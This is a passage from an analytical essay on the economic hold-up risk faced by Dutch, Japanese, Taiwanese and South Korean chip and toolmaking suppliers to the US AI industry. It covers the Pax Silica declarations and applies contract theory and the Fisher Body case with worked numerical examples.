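# Hold-up risk for allied states that supply chips and chipmaking tools to a leading AI power

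## What allied chip suppliers contribute and what they have been promised

Advanced artificial intelligence runs on specialised chips, and the American companies that lead the field cannot get those chips without foreign firms. A Dutch company builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Japanese firms supply materials and factory tools, Taiwanese factories make the processors, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory used alongside them. All four states are friendly to the United States. Besides selling to it, they have between them turned away Chinese customers, put factories on American soil and supported American diplomacy. Some of what they hope for in return, above all access to the most capable AI models, would come later.

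Economists call the danger in such an arrangement hold-up. Once one party has made an investment that is worth much more inside the partnership than outside it, the other uses that dependence to impose worse terms than the investor had expected. For example, a memory maker might build a production line to fit one customer's processor. Before building the line, it can refuse a low price, but afterwards accepting one may be better than leaving the line idle, and the customer knows this.

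How far one side can push the other for better terms depends on what each could do without the other. Dependence is how much a party would lose if its partner stopped dealing with it, even after replacing what it could. Leverage is the ability to change a partner's decision by a threat or an offer that the partner believes. A partner's dependence does not always give a party leverage. American AI depends heavily on Taiwanese factories, but few people would believe a Taiwanese threat to shut them, because Taiwan would be wrecking its own most important industry. The United States is currently the leader, meaning the state furthest ahead in AI. It needs its suppliers badly, but their position could weaken if it came to need them less.

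### From design to data centre

Design is the first step in making an AI processor, and American companies do most of it. Nvidia and the large cloud companies design the processors with software from firms such as Synopsys and Cadence. Computable's *Nederland sluit zich aan bij Pax Silica* (2026) describes a division of labour in which the United States contributes AI models, graphics processors and design software, Japan contributes materials and machines, and South Korea and Taiwan contribute chips and advanced production.

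A factory then prints the design onto a silicon disc called a wafer, one layer at a time, by shining patterned light onto a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths allow finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older generation, use light of 193 nanometres for their finest work. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, and chipmakers rely on them for the smallest features of a leading AI processor.

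ASML of Veldhoven is the only company that makes EUV machines. Each is about the size of a school bus, takes months to assemble and costs from $200 million to more than $400 million, according to HotNews.ro's *Mutarea pregătită de SUA privind cea mai valoroasă companie din Europa îngrijorează*. In October 2026 ASML warned that its planned output would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. Chipmakers have a little more choice of DUV machines, which Nikon and Canon of Japan also make.

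ASML's EUV monopoly depends on German and American parts. The company has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and at least one of them, the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT, has no substitute because it is the only source of the optics. The blog longform.social quotes ASML's warning to investors that it would be unable to conduct its business if Zeiss could not keep up production. The light source comes from Cymer in San Diego, which ASML bought in 2013. If the Dutch government withheld EUV machines, it would also be withholding German mirrors and an American light source, and Washington could respond by cutting off the light source. The Dutch government therefore has less leverage than US dependence on the machines would suggest.

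Japan supplies products for many steps of chipmaking. Machines called coater/developers coat the wafer with light-sensitive resist before each exposure and develop the image afterwards. Tokyo Electron held 91% of the market for these machines in 2025, according to an investor note from Envalith. Other Japanese firms, including Shin-Etsu Chemical, are leading sellers of resist and wafers. The 91% figure does not represent Japan's position across all these products. Japan would be hard to replace mainly because a factory would have to find so many different products elsewhere at once.

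TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) leads in fabrication, the hundreds of steps that turn a blank wafer into working chips. It took a record 72.5% of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which uses data from the research firm TrendForce. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) uses the same data and lists Samsung second with 5.9%, China's SMIC third with 5.4%, Taiwan's United Microelectronics at 3.9% and the US-based GlobalFoundries at 3.2%. Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, puts Taiwan's total share at more than 78%. As Taiwan's representative in Singapore, Tung has a reason to promote Taiwan, but the figure is consistent with TrendForce's. These figures cover all contract chips, including those for phones and cars.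 They probably understate Taiwan's share of AI processor production, because most of the smaller firms, other than Samsung, make older or simpler chips.

A processor also needs to receive data quickly, so memory makers stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which a packaging plant sets beside the processor on a shared base. TSMC does much of this packaging, and South Korean firms make most of the memory. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18% (the shares sum to 101% because of rounding). The two Korean firms' combined share rose to about 83%, from 79% a year earlier. Micron gives the United States a supplier of its own, but it makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

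The packaged processors go into servers for the data centres of American cloud companies. Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn assemble a large share of these servers. Judging by these figures, the leader's need for its suppliers was, if anything, still growing in 2026.

The suppliers need the leader's market too. EUV machines go almost exclusively to the United States and East Asia, and ASML earns only 1% of its revenue in Europe, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). HBM has few large buyers outside the American AI industry. A new production line for either product is a relationship-specific investment, in the sense used in hold-up theory, because it would lose much of its value if American orders stopped.

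### What the allies give beyond ordinary sales

The largest contribution of this kind may be the Chinese business that the suppliers forgo. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine, its most valuable product, to China because the Dutch government has not allowed it, and the Netherlands and Japan have both restricted sales of some less advanced tools since 2023. The cost is hard to measure. ASML's finance chief writes in *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* that the company's Chinese business in DUV machines, the older generation, was stronger than expected in 2025, so the controls have not closed that market. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would also restrict the sale and servicing of ASML's immersion DUV machines, the most capable of that generation. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", HotNews.ro reported, and Dutch and European officials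 warned that it would speed up China's development of competing technology.

Some Chinese competitors seem to be growing, though not in lithography. Counterpoint Research found that CXMT, a Chinese maker of ordinary memory, went from 4% to 10% of the market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in a year. Export controls may not be the cause, because the DRAM market grew by 385% over the same period, and buyers in such a rush will take memory from any supplier that has it.

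When allied suppliers give up sales to China, losing an alternative customer adds more to their hold-up risk than losing the revenue does. A supplier's bargaining power depends on its outside option, meaning what it can get without dealing with its partner. For a maker of chip tools or memory, the biggest possible customer outside the American camp is China. Each Chinese order that an ally refuses at Washington's request makes it more reliant on its remaining customers, and if the refusal helps a Chinese competitor grow, the ally may not be able to win the order back later.

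Factories in the United States are a second contribution. TSMC makes chips in Phoenix, Arizona. Samsung chose Taylor, Texas, for an advanced factory, and SK Hynix chose West Lafayette, Indiana, for a plant to package memory. The firms cannot move these factories home, so the investment is sunk, and it is subject to American law. It also directly reduces the leader's dependence on its allies, because each wafer TSMC makes in Arizona is one that American firms no longer need from Taiwan. This matters little in the short run, since the Arizona plant still relies on engineers, research and suppliers in Taiwan. Investors rarely fund something that weakens their own bargaining position, but the Taiwanese and Korean firms presumably judged that refusing would leave them worse off.

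Allied suppliers also contribute diplomatic alignment, which costs little money but carries risk. Just before the summit that launched Pax Silica, an American supply-chain initiative, Japan and the United States declared that their economic cooperation had become an "indispensable part" of their alliance (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit*). When the initiative produced a second declaration in November 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to "closed, exclusive groupings", according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). American requests also extend to partners' domestic law. Jacob Helberg, the US under-secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, wants assurance that their AI rules will not become too restrictive, as Computable reported.

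### What the leader has promised in return

The main written promise is one sentence in the *Pax Silica Declaration* of December 2025, in which the signatories say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of technologies shaping the AI economy. Elsewhere, the declaration lists frontier foundation models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) as part of the technology supply chain. An ally could fairly read the two passages together as an offer of the best American AI.

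It would be a weak offer, however. "Endeavor" commits a government only to trying. "We" means all the signatories together, so the United States, which has most of the technology in question, takes on no duty of its own. The text does not define a trusted partner or specify who decides which states qualify. It contains no quantities, prices or dates, and nothing about what an ally may do if the access never comes. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard called Pax Silica a non-binding political declaration and contrasted it with NATO's mutual-defence treaty. The wording fits that description, since many sentences begin with "we recognize", "we believe" or "we encourage". Economists would call the declaration an extreme case of an incomplete contract, an agreement that does not settle, or cannot enforce, what happens in some future situations.

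The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, viewed the access clause more favourably. It saw the clause as a reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation that would have rationed AI chip exports by country and that Washington rescinded in May 2025. It also noted that the new offer had so far come with no licensing requirements. This is an improvement for most countries, but a smaller one for these four suppliers, which the old rule had placed in its most favoured group. Washington could also still impose licensing requirements.

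Seven countries signed Pax Silica at its launch: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the number had risen to 25, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. A separate AI Opportunity Statement, on expanding access to AI, had 35 signatories. Such broad membership shows that the leader is willing to offer access widely, but it also means that Japan is offered the same wording as countries that make no essential part of an AI chip.

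The Netherlands joined Pax Silica only in June 2026. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the declaration in Washington during a visit in which he also lobbied against the MATCH Act (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026). He said that membership offered opportunities for the Dutch economy and strengthened the country's trading position (IO+, *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*, 2026). Computable took him to be hinting at more AI funding and high-tech jobs. These are hopes, since the declaration commits nobody to funding or jobs. Signing it also did not settle the dispute over ASML's sales to China.

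Taiwan has not signed Pax Silica. The Philippine Star's *Pax Silica* describes it as a "non-signatory participant", and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists it as a guest. This is probably because the United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan. Taiwan makes most of the processors, but it can claim the promised access only as an unnamed "trusted partner".

On 15 November 2026 ten of the participants also signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan was among them. Helberg expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*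 (2026), but news outlets do not seem to have reported any such signing by early December.

The second declaration, which Tulsa Today printed in full, is more precise than the first about what the participants should guard. It defines sensitive technologies to include the means of producing AI components, which fits lithography machines and memory lines well, and it calls their protection a "shared endeavor". Access now appears only in the preamble, where the signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". They plan working groups, and the State Department has proposed five: on pro-innovation policy, adoption of AI in key sectors, supply-chain cooperation, security hubs, and security and resilience. The group on adoption comes closest to the question of who may use which models. It might still produce a firmer commitment on access, but it is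 too early to judge.

Both texts also commit the signatories to reducing "excessive dependencies". The phrase is aimed at China, whose hold over rare earths worries all of them, but the wording is not limited to China. An American official could also apply it to reliance on a single Taiwanese manufacturer or Dutch toolmaker. The second text calls for building up trusted capabilities "across the participants", which would favour spreading production among allies over bringing it all to the United States, but it does not specify how much each country should produce.

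Neither declaration is binding, so either side could in principle neglect its commitments, but the United States has more freedom to do so in practice. Its foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to foreign goods made with US technology, which lets Washington stop many sales to China whether or not the supplier's government agrees. Washington also controls the access it has offered. According to The Standard, the Commerce Department moved within a day of the San Francisco signing to restrict remote use of advanced AI chips through overseas data centres. China was the apparent target, but the department could narrow an ally's access in the same way. That ally would have no clause to invoke, and would have to bargain using whatever it still supplies that American firms cannot get elsewhere.

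## The economic theory of hold-up, applied to a chip supplier

Economists developed the theory of hold-up to explain why some firms buy their suppliers instead of signing contracts with them. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, attributed many such purchases to fear of what a partner might do once an investment was in place. They gave the example of a printer who runs a press for a publisher at $5,500 a day. Operating the press costs $1,500 a day and paying it off costs another $4,000, so the printer just breaks even. Only one other publisher would use the press, and it would pay at most $3,500 a day. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut its payment to just over $3,500, and the printer will accept because he has no better offer and the money still covers his operating costs.

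The $2,000 that the publisher can take is what Klein and colleagues call an appropriable quasi-rent, the part of an asset's earnings that exceeds what the next-best customer would pay. It differs from a monopoly profit because any number of printers might have competed for the publisher's business, and the winner became vulnerable only after installing his press. A monopolist may have nothing that a particular customer can seize if other customers would pay just as much. ASML is a monopolist, and several chipmakers want its EUV machines, so no single chipmaker can easily force worse terms on it. A government with influence over most of those chipmakers would be a greater danger.

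An asset can be specific to one partner in several ways. *Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein, 2009) lists the economist Oliver Williamson's categories, which include location, physical design, workers' skills, timing, brand names and "dedicated assets", meaning capacity a firm builds to serve one customer. An HBM line that a Korean firm sizes to Nvidia's orders is a dedicated asset. If the firm's engineers also spend years learning one processor's requirements, their skills are specific too.

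Williamson saw hold-up as a form of opportunism, which he defined as "self-interest seeking with guile". Klein considers this misleading. In his account, hold-up can happen without deception. It occurs when conditions change in a way the contract does not cover and the gain from exploiting the change exceeds the value of a good reputation. If Klein is right, a leading AI power could hold up an ally despite having meant its promises when it made them.

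### The supplier's decision in numbers

Suppose an allied firm must sink 40 (in, say, billions of dollars) into a plant before it can sell anything. The plant's output is worth 100 to the leader, which could otherwise use an alternative worth *s*, such as a weaker chip from another source. For now, the supplier has no other customer and no running costs. The two sides settle the price only after the supplier has built the plant. They gain 100 − *s* by dealing with each other and split this gain evenly, so the supplier receives (100 − *s*)/2. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) also uses an even split.

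| Leader's alternative (*s*) | Supplier receives | Supplier's profit after sinking 40 | Joint gain from building the plant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 40 | 30 | −10 | 20 |
| 60 | 20 | −20 | 0 |

The supplier invests only if *s* is 20 or less. The plant is worth building for the two sides together as long as *s* is below 60, because it adds 100 − *s* and costs 40. When *s* is between 20 and 60, the supplier refuses to build a plant that would have made both sides better off. At *s* = 40, for example, the leader gets only 40 from its alternative, when it could have had 70.

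In this example, nobody cheats the supplier, but the factory is never built because the supplier foresees the low price. The leader's alternative lowers the price even if the leader never uses it. If the supplier did build at *s* = 40, the leader would still buy from it, but would pay 30 instead of 50.

Advanced AI might make the leader self-sufficient after the supplier has built its plant. If it does, which happens with probability *p*, then *s* = 100 and the input adds nothing. Otherwise *s* = 0. The supplier expects to receive 50 × (1 − *p*), which covers its cost of 40 only if *p* is at most 0.2. A one-in-four chance of self-sufficiency would therefore deter the supplier, even though the plant remains a good joint investment until *p* reaches 0.6. The relevant *p* is the probability that the leader becomes self-sufficient before the plant has earned back its cost. A memory line that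 pays for itself in two years might therefore be a safe investment, while a research programme for a new lithography machine, which takes ten years or more to pay for itself, might not be.

If a rival buyer would pay 20 for the plant's output, the supplier can count on that 20 plus half of the remaining gain, for a total of 60 − *s*/2. It now breaks even at *s* = 40 instead of 20. The rival's offer raises the price by 10 even if the rival buys nothing. If AI does make the leader self-sufficient, the supplier can sell to the rival, so it will tolerate a *p* of up to 0.5. In this example, an ally that turns away a Chinese customer gives up 10 for as long as the leader needs it and 20 once the leader does not.

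Payment in advance works better still. At *s* = 40 the supplier is 10 short, so the leader can hand over 10 before construction starts. The leader then ends up with 60 (its 70 less the advance) instead of 40. It can profitably cover the supplier's shortfall at any *s* below 60, so all the plants worth building get built. But the leader must know that the supplier will spend the money as agreed, and it is easier to check that a factory exists than that engineers are doing their best work.

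The Pax Silica Declaration has the opposite timing, since access to American AI comes last. Suppose this access is worth 20 to the supplier in the example. At *s* = 40 the supplier needs another 10 to break even, so it will invest only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the leader will keep its word.

Some of these results depend on how the parties bargain. Che and Sákovics (2019), in *To trade, or not to trade, that is the question*, note that some economists treat alternatives as outside options, which a party can take up only by leaving the talks. Under that rule, a leader with an alternative worth 40 would be bluffing if it threatened to leave, because it gets 50 by staying. The supplier would keep its 50 until *s* passed 50 and would go on investing until *s* reached 60, so the problem of missing factories would disappear. The even split of 100 − *s* probably fits chips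 better, because the leader can use its alternative while the talks continue, for example by buying memory from Micron during a dispute with SK Hynix. But the danger from AI is the same under either rule. If the leader becomes fully self-sufficient, the parties have nothing left to bargain over, and without a rival buyer the supplier's limit is still *p* = 0.2.

### Hold-up, broken promises and obsolescence

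A supplier can do badly after AI advances without having suffered hold-up. Three kinds of loss are easy to confuse, and each needs a different remedy.

Strictly defined, hold-up can occur even if the leader's needs don't change. Suppose *s* is 40 throughout and the leader agrees, before construction, to pay 50. Once the plant is finished, the leader demands new terms. The plant is of no use to anyone else, so the supplier settles for 30, which is 20 less than agreed. A rival buyer or an enforceable price would have protected the supplier.

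Suppose instead that the leader pays the full 50 on time, and has also promised later access to its best AI models. By the time the access is due, AI has replaced the supplier's input, and the leader withholds the access. Power has shifted to the leader, and the broken promise hurts the supplier even if it could sell its plant to someone else at full price. The supplier's mistake was to deliver before it received the access. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem: a promise fails because the promiser will later gain by breaking it, and everyone can foresee this. Receiving the access earlier would help the supplier, but finding another buyer for the input would not make the leader keep its promise.

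In ordinary obsolescence, the leader finds a better technology and stops ordering. The supplier may lose everything it hoped to earn, but the leader has broken no promise, because it never agreed to keep buying. Klein and colleagues make a similar distinction in discussing Westinghouse's cancellation of contracts to supply uranium. The economist Paul Joskow had interpreted the cancellation as a sharing of risks that both sides anticipated. Klein and colleagues write that, on this interpretation, the cancellation was not opportunistic, because their definition requires opportunistic behaviour to be unanticipated.

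The example with AI involves both obsolescence and hold-up. Above *p* = 0.6, the risk of obsolescence alone makes the plant a bad investment for everybody. Between 0.2 and 0.6, the supplier stays out because it would bear the whole cost and receive only half the gain, which is a hold-up problem that better terms could solve. Allied governments that want compensation for the risk of AI would have a stronger case if they separated the two problems, since customers don't normally insure suppliers against technological progress.

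### Who decides when the contract is silent

Klein and colleagues explained why contracts between separate firms can go wrong, but not why one firm buying the other should help. Grossman and Hart gave an answer based on control. In one of their examples, a publisher contracts with a printer for a certain number of copies, then finds that another print run would be profitable. The contract does not cover a second run, so whoever owns the press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart call this power a residual right of control, the right to decide how an asset is used where the contract does not specify it, and they define ownership as having such rights.

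In their model, two managers first make investments that no contract can specify, and later decide how to use their firms' assets. By then both know everything relevant, so they always negotiate the best available decision. The investments are still inefficient because, when choosing them, each manager gives half the weight to what would happen if talks broke down, even though talks never do. The leader's alternative *s* works the same way in the chip example.

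Buying the supplier would not simply remove the problem, because the supplier's manager would then have less reason to invest. The new owner cannot credibly promise to interfere only when it would help, since residual rights cover situations that nobody can list in advance. Grossman and Hart conclude that control is best placed where it distorts the important investments least. This seems to favour leaving firms such as ASML and TSMC independent, because what they sell depends so much on their engineers' efforts. But the argument concerns joint gains, and a government worried about security might still prefer control.

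Governments can also obtain some of these rights without buying anything. Grossman and Hart's definition of ownership excludes rights that a government has taken by force, and export controls take rights from owners in a comparable way. ASML owns the machines it builds, but Dutch export controls and the American foreign direct product rule can each limit where it sells them. In the running example, a ban on selling to the rival buyer costs the supplier 10 in its bargain with the leader, although the supplier still owns its whole plant.

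A third party with a veto can make hold-up worse. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, imagine a chef who can spend 100 learning a cuisine to cook for a tycoon on a yacht. The meals are worth 240 to the tycoon. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he and the chef split the 240, and the chef's 120 covers his costs. If the skipper owns it, the chef needs the agreement of both men, and a three-way split gives him only 80, so he does not learn the cuisine. For the chip supplier at *s* = 0, a third party whose consent is essential would reduce the supplier's share from 50 to about 33, which is less than the 40 it must sink. The supplier would stay out even though the leader had no alternative. ASML, which needs mirrors from Zeiss and permission from more than one government, may be in this position, although long-standing partners presumably do not renegotiate every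 sale from scratch.

Hart and Moore also define ownership of an asset solely as the power to exclude other people from using it. This fits access to frontier AI models rather well, because the models mostly run on computers that American companies control, and a company (or a government instructing it) can shut a foreign user out. A country that rebuilds its industries around such a model is making a relationship-specific investment, and could later face hold-up as a customer as well as a supplier.

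### Whether a better contract would help

If hold-up comes from gaps in contracts, the obvious remedy is better contracts. How well they work depends partly on whom the investment benefits. Che and Hausch (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, distinguish "selfish" investments, which directly benefit the investor, from "cooperative" ones, which directly benefit its partner.

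Suppose a memory maker can spend 20 to cut its production costs by 30. Under a fixed-price contract it keeps the whole 30, so it goes ahead. Now suppose it can instead spend 20 on an improvement that makes its memory worth 30 more to the leader, but is too complicated for a court to judge. Under a fixed price the memory maker receives the same payment with or without the improvement, so it gains nothing by making it. Without any contract it could bargain afterwards for half of the 30. That 15 doesn't cover the 20 it spent, but it is more than the contract offered. Che and Hausch prove a general result of this kind. As Vercammen states it in *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs*, contracts have no value if the investment is purely cooperative and the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate. Vercammen also shows that contracts can regain their value under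 different assumptions about what buyer and seller know.

Much of allied suppliers' investment is cooperative in this sense, because finer lithography and faster memory are valuable mainly for what customers can make with them. But few of these investments are purely cooperative. A new memory line also lowers its owner's costs, and its wafer output is easy to count. Che and Hausch's result therefore seems more worrying for research and quality than for capacity, which an ordinary purchase agreement can cover.

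Option contracts can deal with capacity. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, study a contract that lets the seller decide whether to deliver and sets one payment for delivery and another for non-delivery. They prove that such a contract can make both investment and trade efficient, provided that courts can verify delivery. In the running example at *s* = 40, the leader could agree to pay 45 if the supplier delivers and nothing if it does not. The leader could then no longer push the price down to 30 after construction, because the supplier would deliver and claim its 45. Both sides would gain, the supplier by 5 and the leader by 15. The contract would protect the supplier even if AI made its input worthless, since the leader would still owe 45 on delivery. A leader that anticipated this would presumably ask for a lower price.

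A supplier with an option contract might deliver poor quality and collect the money anyway. In theory this makes option contracts useless for purely cooperative investment, though Hoppe and Schmitz, in *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?*, found that they encouraged such investment among participants in a laboratory experiment. In practice, a government could also forbid the delivery that triggers the payment. Firms can sue each other over a purchase contract, but an ally has no comparable court in which to sue the United States over an export restriction.

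*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) raises a deeper objection to models of hold-up. These models usually assume that the parties cannot describe future technology in a contract but can calculate how much each outcome will be worth to them. Maskin and Tirole argue that parties who can calculate these values could write the contract in terms of them and fill in the physical details later. For example, a Dutch negotiator cannot describe the AI models of 2032 but could estimate the probability that access to them will be worth 10 or 30 to the Dutch economy. The contract would then need a procedure that gives both sides a reason to report honestly which case has arisen.

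Maskin and Tirole prove that under fairly general conditions such a contract does as well as one that describes everything, if the parties can commit not to renegotiate. In the models economists typically use, this holds even if the parties can renegotiate, provided they are at least slightly averse to risk. Maskin and Tirole accept that the costs of writing contracts matter in reality, but they criticize the logic of the models. Hart and Moore responded in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model intended to give the idea of incomplete contracts a rigorous basis.

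This dispute probably matters less to allied suppliers than to economists, because a procedure for establishing what the leader owes is useful only if somebody can enforce the result. The Pax Silica Declaration has neither a procedure nor an enforcer. Still, Maskin and Tirole's argument suggests that the unpredictability of AI does little to excuse the declaration's vagueness, since the signatories could have agreed on the value of what each ally should receive without knowing what the technology would look like.

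### Promises that the parties enforce themselves

Klein and colleagues cite evidence that firms very seldom use legal sanctions and mainly discipline each other by threatening to take their business elsewhere. Economists call an agreement enforced this way a relational contract. It holds as long as each side expects to gain more from future dealings than from cheating now.

Suppose the leader and the supplier trade every year, the supplier must sink 40 each time, and *s* is 40. They agree informally on a price of 45. The leader then gets 55 a year, which is 15 more than its alternative. If it breaks its word and pays only 30, it saves 15 that year, but the supplier never invests again, and the leader loses 15 in each later year in which it would have needed the input. Let *q* be the probability, each year, that the leader will still need the supplier the next year. Ignoring interest, the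 leader's expected future loss is 15*q*/(1 − *q*), which is at least as large as the 15 it saves only if *q* is at least one-half. A higher price is harder to sustain. At 50, the leader would save 20 by cheating and lose only 10 in each later year of need, so *q* must be at least two-thirds.

The promise can therefore fail before AI has replaced anything, once the leader expects that it soon will. Klein says relationships have a "self-enforcing range", within which the value of future business is enough to make both sides keep their promises, and he thinks hold-ups occur when an unexpected event pushes a relationship outside that range. In the example, news from an AI laboratory that reduced *q* from 0.9 to 0.4 would be such an event.

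A known end date is worse, because in the final year the leader has no future business to lose. It will cheat that year, so the supplier will not invest. The year before then becomes the last one that matters, and the same reasoning applies to it and to every earlier year. Klein and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote and suggest two solutions. An outside party can enforce the agreement, or the potential cheater can have a reputation it values in its dealings with others. The United States has such a reputation to protect, since Japan and South Korea would notice if it broke a promise to the Netherlands.

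Reputation might not be enough to restrain the leader if AI replaced many allied inputs at about the same time. Klein and colleagues discuss a comparable case, in which a company has finished building its franchise chain and could drop all its franchisees at once. They think the effect on its brand's resale value would only partly restrain the company. A self-sufficient leader would similarly have less need for a good reputation among suppliers, though it would still want allies for military and diplomatic reasons.

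A supplier could also invest in stages. Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, show that even when hold-up would deter a seller from making a single investment, the seller can make a sequence of gradually smaller ones. The buyer keeps paying because it wants the next investment. A chip supplier could build its plant in phases, starting each phase only after the leader had paid for the one before. If the leader then refused to pay, the supplier would lose the cost of one phase and not the full 40. How finely the supplier can divide its investment depends on the technology, since half a lithography machine is worth nothing.

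Che and Sákovics (2004) model a related case, in which a supplier that has not yet invested can still do so while negotiations continue. If the buyer expects such a supplier to invest tomorrow, the buyer offers it a worse price today, which makes waiting less attractive and investing at once more so. Once the supplier has invested, though, it gets no more than in the simple model. A supplier facing *s* = 40 would still receive 30 for a plant that cost 40, and would still refuse to invest.

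In their 2019 paper, Che and Sákovics show how a contract could help such a supplier. When the opportunity to trade is likely to last, a good contract lowers what the two parties together would get if they failed to trade. For example, an exclusivity agreement that prevented the leader from using part of its alternative, so that *s* fell from 40 to 20, would bring the supplier back to break-even. They find that such contracts can support even purely cooperative investment, contrary to Che and Hausch's earlier result. Itoh and Morita also find a role for formal contracts in repeated dealings. Their result depends on the possibility that specialising for one partner reduces what the parties can get without trading, as when a production line tuned to one processor becomes worse at making ordinary memory.

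These more hopeful results all depend on the parties expecting to keep dealing with each other. In Che and Sákovics's model, the standard predictions return when the talks are likely to break down after the first round. An allied supplier may lose sales later to AI self-sufficiency, and the expectation of this loss therefore weakens the informal arrangements that protect the supplier now.

### The dispute over Fisher Body

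Economists have argued for decades over whether their favourite example of hold-up took place. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body. The exclusive deal protected Fisher, which had to build expensive plants for one customer. To protect General Motors, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6%, with further limits based on market prices. Demand for closed bodies then grew much faster than the firms had expected. According to Klein and colleagues (1978), General Motors found the price too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to the car factories. General Motors bought the rest of Fisher in 1926.

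Ronald Coase, whose work on why firms exist started this line of research, rejected the Fisher Body hold-up story. Truth on the Market's *Klein v. Coase III* (2007) recounts his argument that the hold-up never happened, because Fisher had neither put its plants in the wrong places nor used inefficient methods. Organizations and Markets' *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006) summarises two other reasons that have been given for the merger: better coordination of production and inventories, and closer collaboration in learning.

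Klein changed his account in response. In an extract from his reply, published by Organizations and Markets in 2007, he accepts that the plants were not in the wrong places but maintains that Fisher held up General Motors in 1922. In his later article, he writes that Fisher only threatened to refuse the new sites, and agreed to them once General Motors had paid half of the extra capital costs. The pricing formula kept its 17.6% margin, even though the margin was meant to give Fisher a return on capital it no longer had to provide. Fisher's profits rose, and production stayed efficient.

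This version is plausible, and it fits the theory of Grossman and Hart, in which renegotiation moves money between the parties without wasting any. It also makes hold-up much harder to detect, because a successful hold-up that leaves no misplaced factories behind can look exactly like an ordinary change of terms. Brooks (2016), in *The holdup game*, concludes that hold-up is well defined in theory but "remains elusive" when one tries to identify it in practice. The indirect evidence is stronger. Firms integrate more when they make specific investments, a finding that a colleague quoted by Klein called one of the great successes of research on industry. Firms apparently take precautions against hold-up, which may be one reason clear cases are rare.

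### When the leader fears its suppliers

If Klein is right about Fisher Body, the contract that protected the supplier's investment also let it hold up its much larger customer. Klein and colleagues had already noted that the printer could hold up the publisher, for instance by inventing breakdowns and asking for more money, if the publisher could not quickly find another press. American cloud companies are in a similar position to the publisher, because they have sunk large sums into data centres that are of little use without allied chips.

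A buyer with this fear may pay for protection it would not otherwise want. Klein and colleagues mention a publisher that keeps standby facilities only to improve its bargaining position. In the running example, suppose the supplier has built its plant and the leader has no alternative, so each side receives 50. The leader can spend 15 on standby capacity that raises *s* to 40. It would then receive 70, or 55 after paying for the capacity, a gain of 5. The supplier's receipts would fall from 50 to 30. Because the standby capacity sits idle, the two sides together lose the 15 it cost.

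Some duplication is useful as insurance. An earthquake or a blockade could stop deliveries from Taiwan altogether, and the leader would then need the standby capacity. With the same numbers, that capacity would be worth its cost to the two sides together if the chance of such a stoppage were at least 37.5%. The threshold would be lower if the stoppage did more damage than the example assumes. A plant like TSMC's in Arizona also produces chips every day instead of sitting idle. An American official can honestly defend a project as insurance even if it also lowers the price the United States will have to pay its allies, and the allies may find it hard to tell which purpose matters more.

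The leader can also lose by building standby capacity. A supplier that expects it will not build its plant, leaving the leader with 25, which is the 40 from its own inferior capacity less the 15 it spent. The leader would have done better to promise not to duplicate the supplier's work and keep its original 50. But the supplier knows that once its plant is built, the leader would gain 5 by breaking that promise.

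## Laboratory experiments on hold-up and promises

Standard models of hold-up assume that both parties care only about their own gains, so in these models an unenforceable promise has no effect. Economists have tested this by having people play hold-up games for real money. Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), in *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, ran a simple version with students in Stockholm. A seller decides whether to invest 60 Swedish kronor, then worth between $7 and $8. If the seller invests, the pair has 100 kronor to divide. The buyer, who sits in another room, proposes a division, and the seller accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, neither player receives anything and the seller has lost the 60. Each pair plays only once, and anonymously.

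Suppose both players care only about money. Once the seller has spent the 60, they will accept even 1 krona, so the buyer offers no more than that. A seller who foresees this does not invest. The game is harsher on the seller than the chip example, which assumed an even split, because here the buyer has all the bargaining power.

### How much people invest without protection

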